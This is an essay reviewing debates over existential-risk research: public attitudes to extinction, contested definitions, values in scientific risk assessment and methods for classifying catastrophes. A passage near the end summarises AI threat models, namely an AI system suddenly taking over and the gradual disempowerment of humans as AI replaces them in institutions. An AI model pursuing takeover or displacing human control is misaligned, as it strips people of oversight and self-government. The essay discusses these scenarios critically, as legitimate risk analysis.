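*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent evidence on extinction in particular, from surveys and experiments run from 2022 to 2024. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% thought that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad. The Americans' strongest reasons were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died, all of which people can accept without being utilitarians.

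Whether people think reducing extinction risk should come first depends on how they are asked. In a survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 others ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to reach 30% for reducing it to be the top priority. The median Chinese respondent's figures were 15% and 40%.

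These thresholds are far higher than expected-value reasoning would suggest if the future is as valuable as longtermists believe. Coleman and colleagues therefore taught this reasoning to some of their 568 American participants in a 10- to 15-minute course, and most of those trained could do the practice problems afterwards. When asked to apply the method to extinction, they gave it no higher priority than the untrained group did, and their median estimate of its likelihood was lower, at 5% rather than 12%. Perhaps they couldn't transfer the method to a new subject, or were already reasoning in roughly this way. But the result casts doubt on the idea that the public would put extinction first if it understood expected value.

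### What the public shares and what it rejects

Most participants in these studies think that extinction would be bad, that adding happy people improves the world and that future people matter. They don't think that a larger happy population is always better, and they don't prioritise preventing extinction over healthcare or reducing poverty. They therefore agree with parts of both total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, but much less with the claims that make the far future outweigh everything else.

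None of these experiments tested whether people think that posthuman lives would be better than ours, or that a permanent halt to technological progress would be comparable to extinction. Cremer and Kemp object most to these ideas, and they are probably right that few people share them, but that is a guess.

The evidence also comes from a narrow group of participants and researchers. Nearly all the participants were online volunteers in the United States and Britain, apart from 143 people in China, and Lucius Caviola is an author of all three sets of experiments. His collaborators on the population study included a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, which has published much of the case for longtermism. The researchers published their data and preregistered several of the studies, so there is no particular reason to distrust the results. But samples like these can't show what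 "most humans alive now believe", in Cremer and Kemp's phrase.

### Should the field mirror public opinion?

Even if the field's values are as unusual as Cremer and Kemp think, they could still be right, as moral minorities often have been. Early opponents of slavery were a small minority in most places, and in the 1780s Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, argued for legalising sex between men in writings he didn't dare to publish.

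Cremer and Kemp can accept all this, since they object only to relying exclusively on an uncommon view. Their proposal that public intuitions should constrain theory is harder to defend. Bentham would have been a worse theorist if he had let eighteenth-century opinion constrain him. The exception for experts with strong arguments helps, but somebody has to judge which arguments are strong, and a majority may not recognise a good argument against its own intuitions. The proposal makes more sense as a limit on the policies a field promotes than on the ideas its members explore.

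Some defenders of the field argue that an unrepresentative group of researchers may suit everyone. People with different values each do best, by their own standards, if they can concentrate on what they care about most. Longtermists care an unusual amount about one small field, while people with other values have far more influence over nearly everything else. Both sides gain from this, as they would from trade, and both would be worse off if every field had the same mix of values as the public. This is a good reply to the argument from moral uncertainty, because society as a whole can hedge between moral views without balancing them inside each institution.

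It works only if other people lose little by leaving the subject to longtermists, which is doubtful. Other people care about extinction too. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' study thought that 2% of global income goes to reducing the risk and that 11% should. Policies to reduce the risk could also affect everyone. A worldwide surveillance system of the kind Bostrom has discussed might seem justified to someone thinking of 10⁵² future lives, but disastrous to everyone else.

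Defenders answer that a niche research field can't impose such a policy, because democratic governments consult many other groups first. Cremer and Kemp's examples of the field's political influence are a weak reply, since a mention in a UN report doesn't amount to control over policy. Specialisation is a reasonable defence of who does the research, but a poor one for letting the same people be the only advisers on what to do about the risks, whether or not they have that much influence yet. Longtermists would add that future people can't vote or answer surveys either, so a field that copied present opinion would leave them out.

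Survey answers depend on wording, which is a problem for both sides. Critics can quote the 23% who found extinction uniquely bad without a prompt, and defenders can quote the 77% who did so after reading about a wonderful future. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that Schubert and colleagues' results depend heavily on framing, and they want researchers to add deliberation, giving people time to learn and argue before they answer.

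Deliberation would not necessarily favour Cremer and Kemp's position. Caviola and colleagues found that prompting people to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the better total well-being, as total utilitarianism recommends. But Coleman and colleagues' training in expected value didn't change participants' priorities much. Citizens who thought hard about extinction might come to agree with existential-risk researchers about how bad it would be, but still want to spend the money on hospitals.

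## Can catastrophe be studied without taking a moral position?

Cremer and Kemp think the field's values are hard to identify, and so hard to compare with the public's, because researchers have built them into the definition of existential risk. Anyone who uses the definition to estimate a probability has already taken a position on which futures would be good, perhaps without noticing. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study the causes of catastrophe separately from its ethics. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can make this kind of separation.

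### Three definitions

In 2013 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could cause the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically damage its "potential for desirable future development". *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) dropped "potential" and defined an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. In *The Precipice*, Ord later shortened Bostrom's definition to a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

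Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrived at their wording through an example in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime had already done most of the damage. Under Bostrom's definition, the catastrophe is the takeover, which seems right. But if there had been a slight chance of escaping the regime, the loss would not have been certain to be permanent, and it is unclear whether his definition would apply.

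Expected value solves this problem. Suppose the future was worth 100 units before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5%. The takeover reduces the future's expected value from 100 to 5. If the chance of escape later disappears, humanity loses the remaining 5, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would say it has suffered two existential catastrophes.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that defining existential catastrophe by lost potential is equivalent in theory to defining it by lost expected value, even though "potential" sounds more neutral than "value". If humanity's potential were the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse wouldn't reduce it at all, because that future would still be possible. To avoid this result, we have to take account of how likely each future is, which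 brings us back to expected value.

All three definitions therefore require somebody to say which futures are better. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write that "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world, so a Buddhist or a Kantian could use their definition as easily as a utilitarian. This is a decent defence against the charge that their wording tacitly assumes total utilitarianism. But nobody can list existential risks, or estimate their probability, until they have decided what they care about. Ord must have done so to estimate a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century.

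Cremer and Kemp think Ord decided in favour of the techno-utopian approach. They point out that he focuses heavily on transhumanist expansion into space in the last chapter of *The Precipice*. He also treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they complain that he doesn't explain why farming, cities or states would make a good future more likely.

That complaint has answers. People without farms or industry couldn't deflect an asteroid, which should worry anybody who wants humanity to last. Far fewer of them could be alive at once, which should worry total utilitarians, though perhaps few others. But these are moral and empirical claims that readers might dispute, and Cremer and Kemp are right that the word "potential" doesn't make them explicit.

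They also object that the definitions are too vague for other researchers to replicate a risk assessment. The definitions don't specify how much potential humanity must lose, or how sure we must be that the loss is permanent. Greaves suggests that "a large fraction" could mean 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and she welcomes some vagueness because the concept itself is vague. This seems the least serious of the problems, because researchers who disagree about the fraction can each state a number, though that helps little if they disagree about what they are measuring.

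### The Long Reflection

Ord wants humanity to decide later what its potential is. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security* quotes his three-phase strategy. Humanity should reach "existential security", then undertake a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what our potential is, and then set about achieving it. Existential security is a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". It has to stay low because small risks accumulate. A steady 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years.

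Cremer and Kemp argue that this plan is circular. We can't tell whether we have reached safety until we know what counts as an existential risk. We can't know that until we know what humanity's potential is, and Ord wants to leave that question until after we are safe.

They give the obvious reply themselves. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could rule out most of the futures anyone hopes for. We can try to prevent both without agreeing on an ideal future, just as a woman can step out of the way of a bus without knowing what she wants to do with her life. This reply works well for extinction and for most disasters that would kill billions of people.

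It is much weaker for decisions that close off some futures to protect others. The same woman would need to know what she wanted from life before taking lifelong vows as a nun. Ord could say that we should keep as many options open as possible until the Long Reflection. But he wants to rule out dystopias, so he must mean only the options worth having, and Cremer and Kemp object that we then need to decide now what a dystopia is. Options also conflict. A permanent ban on genetically modifying people would close off posthuman futures, while allowing modification might close off a future in which everyone is still biologically like us, and we can't tell which loss is worse by counting options.

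Transhumanists see slower technological progress as a risk, while others worry about faster progress. Cremer and Kemp add that even COVID-19, a much smaller crisis than those Ord has in mind, brought people with different ideas of a good society into conflict. Governments had to choose between liberty and safety as the disease spread.

So the circularity affects only part of Ord's plan. People can start work on asteroids and pandemics today without a theory of human potential. But if reaching security means choosing between, say, a stable world government and a freer but more dangerous world, they will have to do some of the reflecting first.

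### Four separate inquiries

To avoid these difficulties, Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the field's subject into four. The example questions here are illustrations.

| Inquiry | What it covers | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | How good or bad human extinction would be | Is extinction bad only because people would suffer and die, or also because future people would never live? |
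| Existential ethics | Which forms of society are good, today and in the deep future | Would it be a tragedy if humanity never left Earth? |
| Catastrophic risks | What causes global catastrophes and how likely they are | How likely is a volcanic eruption to ruin enough harvests to kill a tenth of humanity? |
| Extinction risks | What could cause human extinction and how likely it is | If a nuclear war killed most people, could the survivors die out? |

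Cremer and Kemp regard both kinds of ethics as mainly philosophical, and think catastrophic and extinction risks are well suited to scientific study. A volcanologist can help answer the question about harvests without having an opinion on whether humanity should settle other planets.

Separating the study of extinction from moral judgements about it would help people who disagree about ethics to use the same research. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, but not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. Greaves notes that some people doubt extinction would be very bad, either because they care far more about reducing suffering than increasing happiness or because of what humans do to other animals. All of them could accept the same estimate of the probability of extinction. Cotton-Barratt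 and Ord recommended in 2015 that people say "extinction risk" whenever that term will do, so the two sides are closer on this point than the dispute over definitions suggests.

Even defining "extinction" requires deciding who counts. Cremer and Kemp want to study the fate of *Homo sapiens*. Greaves, like Bostrom, thinks it needn't concern us if our descendants evolve into another species, so the best extinction-based definition she can find refers to Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. If genetically modified people replaced us, humanity would be extinct by Cremer and Kemp's standard but not by hers. A scientist could work with either definition, but choosing between them depends on whose survival we care about.

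A bigger problem is that some of the outcomes researchers worry about don't fit the scheme. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might kill relatively few people, so it needn't be a global catastrophe in the usual sense, and it isn't extinction. Existential ethics could explain why it would be bad, but none of the four inquiries would clearly cover how likely it is. Cremer and Kemp suggest in a footnote that researchers could begin by specifying dystopias that would be bad according to most theories of value.

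Greaves has a more complete solution. She would let moral judgement pick out the outcomes that deserve attention, then have researchers analyse each one in less moral terms. For example, political scientists could ask how likely a government is to use AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, even if they disagree about how bad that would be. She warns that anyone who replaces a moral description with a factual one relies on their own beliefs about which cases matter. But those beliefs would then affect the choice of topics, where critics can see their influence and suggest other topics.

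### How much evidence is enough?

Choosing topics by their moral importance is compatible with the traditional ideal of value-free science. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas describes how the ideal's defenders wanted to hold science above the brutal cultural differences of the 1930s and 1940s. They distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they test them. Values might influence discovery, but reason and evidence alone should decide which ideas scientists accept.

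Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values also influence which hypotheses scientists accept. He agreed that it proves little to point out that scientists choose their topics or have prejudices. But he argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, and no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. This depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

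Rudner's other example was an actual risk of global catastrophe. He wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered why they had chosen that figure, if they had one, and whether they had consciously thought about the problem this way.

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits to Carl Hempel. To see how it affects a warning, suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and we can prevent it by acting now. Acting when there is no danger causes a loss *F* (a false alarm), and ignoring a real danger causes a loss *M* (a missed catastrophe). Acting has the lower expected loss when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*,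 or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). The table applies this rule to a 5% estimate.

| False alarm costs | Missed catastrophe costs | Act if the probability is above | Expected cost of acting at 5% | Expected cost of ignoring it at 5% | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 | Act |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | Don't act |
| 33 | 99 | 25% | 31.35 | 4.95 | Don't act |

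Two people can therefore agree completely about the evidence and give opposite advice. Somebody who counts all the people who might never live will judge extinction far worse than somebody who counts only the deaths. The last row represents a burdensome precaution, such as the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom has discussed. A terrible outcome doesn't justify every precaution against it, because the threshold also depends on how burdensome the precaution is.

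*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) applies this reasoning to catastrophic risk. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He quotes Douglas's comparison between hospitals and courts. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price wrote the essay after *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He objects that *Nature* couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss leading researchers' warnings with the certainty required.

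Price is surely right that a risk needn't be likely to deserve investigation, because investigating it takes few resources. The editorial's writers might reply that this could still draw attention away from AI's present harms. Price answers that we can deal with both, while admitting that time and money are limited. His argument gives much less support to drastic precautions. Those could do enormous harm themselves, as Cremer and Kemp emphasise, and in that case a risk would have to be more likely to justify them.

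### Could scientists just report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that Rudner's conclusion followed from his premises, but rejected the premise that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that probably contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, that will be wrong for one of them. Adopting the stricter standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should give both of them the probability and let them decide.

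This advice suits catastrophic risk well. A government might use an estimate of the chance of nuclear winter to decide whether to store more food or whether to give up its nuclear weapons, and these decisions need different probability thresholds. A researcher who publishes an estimate of 5% lets the government apply its own threshold to each decision, instead of choosing one for everybody by calling the danger "serious".

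Rudner had anticipated the suggestion. He argued that to report a probability of 5%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 5%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, which requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable. He also admitted that his picture doesn't much resemble science as we know it, in which physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

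These difficulties are worse for catastrophes that have never happened. Researchers have no records of human extinction to work from, as insurers have for house fires, so they must decide which experts to ask, which analogies to use and when to stop looking for errors. Even people who know a machine well can disagree widely about its risk. According to Price, NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the Space Shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Anyone who would have refused to launch at odds worse than 1 in 1,000 had to decide which figure to believe before applying that threshold.

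Researchers can also be wrong in ways their calculations don't include. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that an expert's estimate is the probability of an outcome if the expert's argument is sound. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than they calculated. Nearly all of that estimate comes from a judgement about how far to trust the physicists.

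Gregor Betz (*In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, 2013) argued that science can stay value-free if scientists hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range, state what would follow from certain assumptions, or say only that an outcome is possible. This avoids Rudner's problem because we accept many everyday facts without weighing the consequences of error, and a sufficiently cautious claim can be just as secure.

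Hedging is useful until the claim becomes too vague to act on. Suppose researchers can say only that the probability of a catastrophe is between 2% and 8%. If our threshold for acting is 1%, we should act, and if it is 10%, we shouldn't. But if a missed catastrophe is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%, which falls within the range, so we need a rule for choosing without a definite probability.

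Jeffrey discusses one such rule, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, which tells us to minimise the worst expected loss. Here it favours acting, because the worst expected loss is 0.98 (98% of 1) from acting and 1.52 (8% of 19) from ignoring the danger. Jeffrey considered the rule extremely pessimistic as a general policy, but thought maximum caution was sometimes sensible. He admitted that we have no account of when it is, and we would need one to decide whether to use the rule here.

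The philosopher Katie Steele's 2012 paper *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Such advisers have to put their findings in a form policymakers can use, which usually means simplifying them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. A scientist who wavers between 60% and 70% has to decide whether to use the word, and ought to consider which mistake would be worse.

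Jeffrey's answer is therefore a good rule of conduct, but it doesn't make the science value-free. Researchers who publish probabilities, ranges and assumptions leave much more of the decision to other people than those who publish verdicts. They still have to judge when an estimate is good enough to publish, and the direction of their errors matters more when billions of lives may depend on the estimate.

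### Legitimate and illegitimate values

If values can't be kept out altogether, scientists need a rule for how to use them. In her wider work, Douglas argues that values may influence how much evidence we demand but may not take the place of evidence. Someone who fears a pandemic may reasonably issue a warning on weaker evidence than usual, but would be wrong to raise the estimated probability because a pandemic would be so terrible.

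Researchers who study catastrophe may be tempted to overstate a risk because the outcome would be so bad, but this can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 1% but reports 5% to be on the safe side. A minister who has already accounted for the severity of the outcome by setting her threshold for action at 3% will then act when she should not, because she and the researcher have both adjusted for it. Researchers can be as cautious as they like in their recommendations, but they should report the probability they believe.

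People also disagree about whose values should enter. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino argued that science becomes objective through criticism among people with different background assumptions, who notice what a like-minded group would miss. In the dispute about agriculture, for example, scholars who study societies without farming are more likely to ask why its loss would be a catastrophe. Philip Kitcher was more concerned with what scientists investigate. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he proposed that the research agenda should match what representatives of different viewpoints would choose after learning about the possibilities and listening to one another.

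In *Democratic Values* (2021), Andrew Schroeder argues that when scientists can't avoid a value judgement in what they report to the public, they should generally rely on the values of the public or its representatives, even if they personally disagree. This would stop a small field from choosing everyone's threshold. But a longtermist researcher would have to report conclusions based on values they think are badly mistaken, and future people have no part in forming the public's values. Researchers could reduce the conflict by showing how the conclusion changes under different values, as the threshold table does, and citizens could help choose those values.

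Physicists have already faced this problem. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticises how scientists assessed whether physics experiments could cause a global disaster. The people in charge of the facilities chose the scientists, who applied their personal ideas of acceptable risk. The paper argues that these ideas, even if sincerely held, may not represent the opinions of the public or experts in risk analysis. None of this depended on transhumanism or total utilitarianism. A field could adopt Cremer and Kemp's four inquiries, drop every reference to humanity's potential, and still let a few specialists decide what risk of killing everyone is acceptable.

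### Is the separation consistent?

Cremer and Kemp write that risk analysis "will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden". On the same page, they recommend separating it from ethics "where possible" to make it more objective, which is consistent with that claim. They also want researchers to define their terms precisely and state their assumptions openly. Rudner similarly argued in 1953 that scientists who refused to notice their value judgements would make them haphazardly, and that objectivity required being precise about those judgements.

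*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* quotes philosophers who consider the debate over values in science largely over, at least in the sense that more and more of their colleagues accept that scientific inquiry inherently involves values. The paper itself says only that the value-free view seems to have become less prevalent since 2000. Either way, the shift helps Cremer and Kemp's claim that risk analysis can't be neutral, and makes it harder to cleanly separate the philosophical and scientific inquiries in their scheme.

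Researchers can model how soot spreads after a nuclear war, or how many people would starve, without judging how bad the catastrophe would be. It is harder to keep moral judgement out of deciding how much evidence justifies a warning, because the answer depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. The separation fails for recommendations, and Cremer and Kemp concede that existential ethics is needed to check whether a preventive measure is proportionate and safe.

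The highlights of the 2024 chapter go too far in the other direction when they state that defining existential risk by the loss of value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition doesn't do that by itself, since anyone can apply their own values to it. Cremer and Kemp have a better case against researchers who apply their own values without saying so and then publish a single probability, because readers with other values can't tell how much of that number to accept.

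## Are the field's methods for classifying and estimating risk sound?

A researcher could disclose every value behind a probability estimate and still get the estimate badly wrong. Cremer and Kemp think the field's methods make this likely. They say that researchers make distinctions between kinds of risk that nobody knows enough to make, study hazards but neglect the other factors that make a hazard disastrous, and rely on expected value where it works worst.

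### Existential or merely catastrophic?

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted risks into a grid by whether they affect one person, a region or the whole world, and by whether their victims can endure them. A stolen car is an endurable personal risk, and a fatal crash is a "terminal" one. In the global row, he listed the thinning of the ozone layer as endurable and marked the terminal box with an X for existential risk. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises him for setting the threshold for existential risk needlessly high, which puts disasters that cause suffering across the planet in a lesser class.

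Cremer and Kemp add that nobody can tell which category a disaster belongs in. Economists struggle to forecast growth a year ahead, and historians can't say whether a single global catastrophe would change humanity's path permanently. If a nuclear war killed two billion people, whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the survivors' descendants rebuilt, what sort of government they lived under and whether they fought again. Classifying the war today would require a forecast covering thousands of years.

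Ord draws a milder distinction between risks that could cause an existential catastrophe directly and "risk factors" that make one more likely, and thinks both deserve some resources. Cremer and Kemp consider this distinction speculative too. Ord and others usually treat AI with goals that conflict with ours as a direct risk, but nobody has built the system they have in mind, experts disagree strongly about it, and the many routes from AI to extinction can't all be equally direct.

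They also suspect that this way of classifying risks makes the ones we understand least more likely to count as existential. They write that a field that looks for one hazard capable of killing everybody "will end up writing science fiction". Climate scientists understand warming well enough for people to add up its predicted effects and conclude that it won't kill everyone. Nobody can do the same for a machine that doesn't exist, so it still counts as an existential risk.

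This is a good objection to sorting risks into two bins, but a weaker one to the idea of existential risk. Ord can say that a nuclear war has a small chance of leading to permanent collapse, without having to classify it as existential or not. The line between risks and risk factors doesn't have to determine what gets attention either. Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe this century is 12% if the great powers go to war and 7% if they don't, and the chance of war is 40%. The total risk is then 9%, and preventing war would reduce it by two percentage points, twice as much as eliminating a direct risk of 1%.

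Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much a process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world and the plausible pathways. This question is better but harder, since anyone who could answer it for climate change would know enough to draw the line they say nobody can draw. Their more modest advice is to count more dangers as relevant and to study ordinary global catastrophes for what they reveal about society's weaknesses, which researchers can do without forecasting the distant future.

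### What a list of hazards leaves out

Most books on existential risk discuss a handful of hazards: engineered pandemics, advanced AI, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. Cremer and Kemp argue that listing hazards this way misses disasters in which one failure causes another, and give solar geoengineering as an example. In one version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This doesn't look like a global catastrophe, but the particles fall out within a year or two and somebody has to keep replacing them, while much of the carbon dioxide whose warming they hide stays in the air for centuries.

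Suppose greenhouse gases would have warmed the planet by 4°C, but particles sprayed from aircraft hold the warming to 2°C. A nuclear war then destroys the aircraft and factories, and nobody can replace them for ten years. Most of the warming the particles had prevented arrives within a decade or two, while the survivors are struggling to feed themselves. Societies would otherwise have had perhaps a century to adjust to it. Researchers call this a termination shock, and it has all four components that climate scientists look for in a risk.

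| Component | In this example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A war destroys the aircraft and factories |
| Vulnerability | The climate depends on constant spraying, and farmers can't adapt quickly |
| Exposure | The hidden warming affects the whole planet |
| Response | Governments created the dependence when they tried to limit climate change |

Someone who studied only the war would count its direct victims and perhaps those of the famine caused by its soot, while someone who studied only the spraying might conclude that it was safe as long as it continued. They would have to consider both together to see the danger. They would then also find remedies that do nothing to prevent war, such as keeping spare aircraft in several countries or limiting how much warming the particles offset. These remedies might work quite well, because a short interruption would do little harm if crews could resume spraying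 before the particles fell out of the air.

Researchers had already proposed ways to find such cases. In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2024 chapter first published as a paper in 2018, Avin, Wintle and colleagues classify risks by which critical system a disaster would break, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. In a large asteroid strike, for example, the critical system is the food supply, the damage spreads as dust in the air, and prevention fails because nobody could deflect the asteroid.

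Avin and colleagues classified eight scenarios in this way, including a termination shock. They found that an asteroid impact, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could all cause mass starvation by blocking sunlight. This is a reason to develop food that doesn't need sunlight, which might seem a poor investment if we considered only one of them. But they left the failures of prevention out of their table because the number of cases grows too quickly. A pandemic that escaped from a laboratory and one that vets failed to spot in animals therefore have the same entry, though we would prevent them differently.

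Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, express existential risk as hazard multiplied by vulnerability and exposure. The formula is better read as a reminder to consider all three factors than as a calculation, since nobody has units for vulnerability. Taken literally, it implies that halving any factor halves the risk, and that a society with no vulnerability would be safe from any hazard. Liu and colleagues also accept that vulnerability hardly matters for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made our part of space uninhabitable.

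Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as our need for regular food. Others exist because we failed to act (nobody has built an asteroid defence), acted carelessly (the world depends on a few staple crops), or created them on purpose. Their example of a deliberate one is a nuclear force ready to launch on warning, which is meant to deter an enemy but makes an accidental war more likely. Lawyers and regulators can do little about the first kind but a lot about the rest. Liu and colleagues call their apocalypses "boring" because past civilisations often declined slowly, through many interacting problems rather than one spectacular blow.

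Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the alternative frameworks still don't consider response risk seems too harsh. Liu and colleagues warn that AI surveillance meant to stop terrorists from engineering a pandemic could help a totalitarian government, and could make nuclear war more likely by revealing where a rival hides its missiles. Avin and colleagues include the termination shock, which can happen only because of a response.

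Some work from the field's older institutions also went beyond lists. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies risks by how they start, how they reach a global scale and how they reach everyone, and matches these stages to prevention, response and resilience. Extinction requires all three defences to fail. If a pandemic has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of then becoming a global catastrophe and a 5% chance of then killing everyone, the risk of extinction is 0.1%, and halving any one of these figures halves it. Sandberg worked at Bostrom's institute, so Cremer and Kemp go too far when they say that the techno-utopian approach equates risk with hazard. Their criticism is more accurate about the best-known books.

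Disaster specialists have since become more interested in extreme risks. *What could go wrong?*, a post on the blog Existential Crunch, describes a report by the UN's disaster-risk office on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes. The report attributes many of the worst scenarios to human choices about infrastructure, politics, armies and technology, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to study.

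### Catastrophes that accumulate

Some recent work applies the same idea to AI, a hazard from the standard list. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) describes two examples. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, in which an AI system suddenly takes over, with ones that accumulate. In her scenario, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological threats, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of rights each do limited damage, but together they weaken society until it collapses irreversibly. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which AI replaces people in work, culture and government, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests because they no longer depend on humans.

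Neither scenario would be easy to find by asking which single event could kill everyone. But Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both are still too simple. He notes that their feedback loops only make things worse. For instance, unemployment might weaken democracy, which allows more surveillance, which weakens democracy further. He expects people to notice and resist. Workers would organise, voters would elect different governments and some countries would adopt AI much later than others. He therefore accuses these writers of technological determinism, a charge Cremer and Kemp make against the techno-utopian approach.

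Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social rupture, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. He calls this a "social singularity". It could happen even if the powerful AI never arrived, so he doesn't conclude that we are safer than we thought.

His objection is persuasive against anyone who treats gradual decline as the default future, but it is less clear that the objection makes catastrophe unlikely. Any detailed story about the future is improbable, and resistance could stop a slow disaster or start a war. He identifies more ways the future could unfold but doesn't say how probable they are, so researchers who accept his criticism get a more realistic picture that is harder to use for setting priorities.

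### Bostrom's expected-value sum

Researchers usually set priorities by comparing expected values. Bostrom does this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, starting with the 10¹⁶ people who could live if humanity stayed on Earth. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

He then assumes a future of 10⁵² simulated lives and gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right. He reports that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, but multiplying his figures gives 10³⁰.

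| Version | Lives at stake | Chance the figure is right | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, humanity stays on Earth | 10¹⁶ | Not discounted | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Bostrom, simulated minds | 10⁵² | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| Cremer and Kemp's wording | 10⁵⁴ | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³² |

Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom's result but describe the future as 10⁵⁴ people. His figure of 10⁵⁴ counts years of life, which he converts to 10⁵² lives of about a century each. Calculating from their wording therefore gives an answer 10¹² times larger than the one he printed. Their confusion of units accounts for a factor of a hundred, and his own arithmetical error accounts for the remaining factor of ten billion. He should have written that the reduction was worth a billion trillion times as much as a billion lives.

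The error weakens his case, so he had no motive to make it. The exact numbers also matter little, since his conclusion is the same whether the answer is 10²⁰ or 10³⁰. This is a problem, even if a supporter could call it robustness, because the size of the future settles the conclusion almost regardless of what we know about the project, including whether it would work.

Bostrom also thinks that saving a billion lives would raise or lower total existential risk by enough to outweigh the direct benefit. To compare the two projects, we would therefore need to know whether saving a billion people makes extinction slightly more or less likely, and by how much, but nobody can measure effects as small as 10⁻²⁰.

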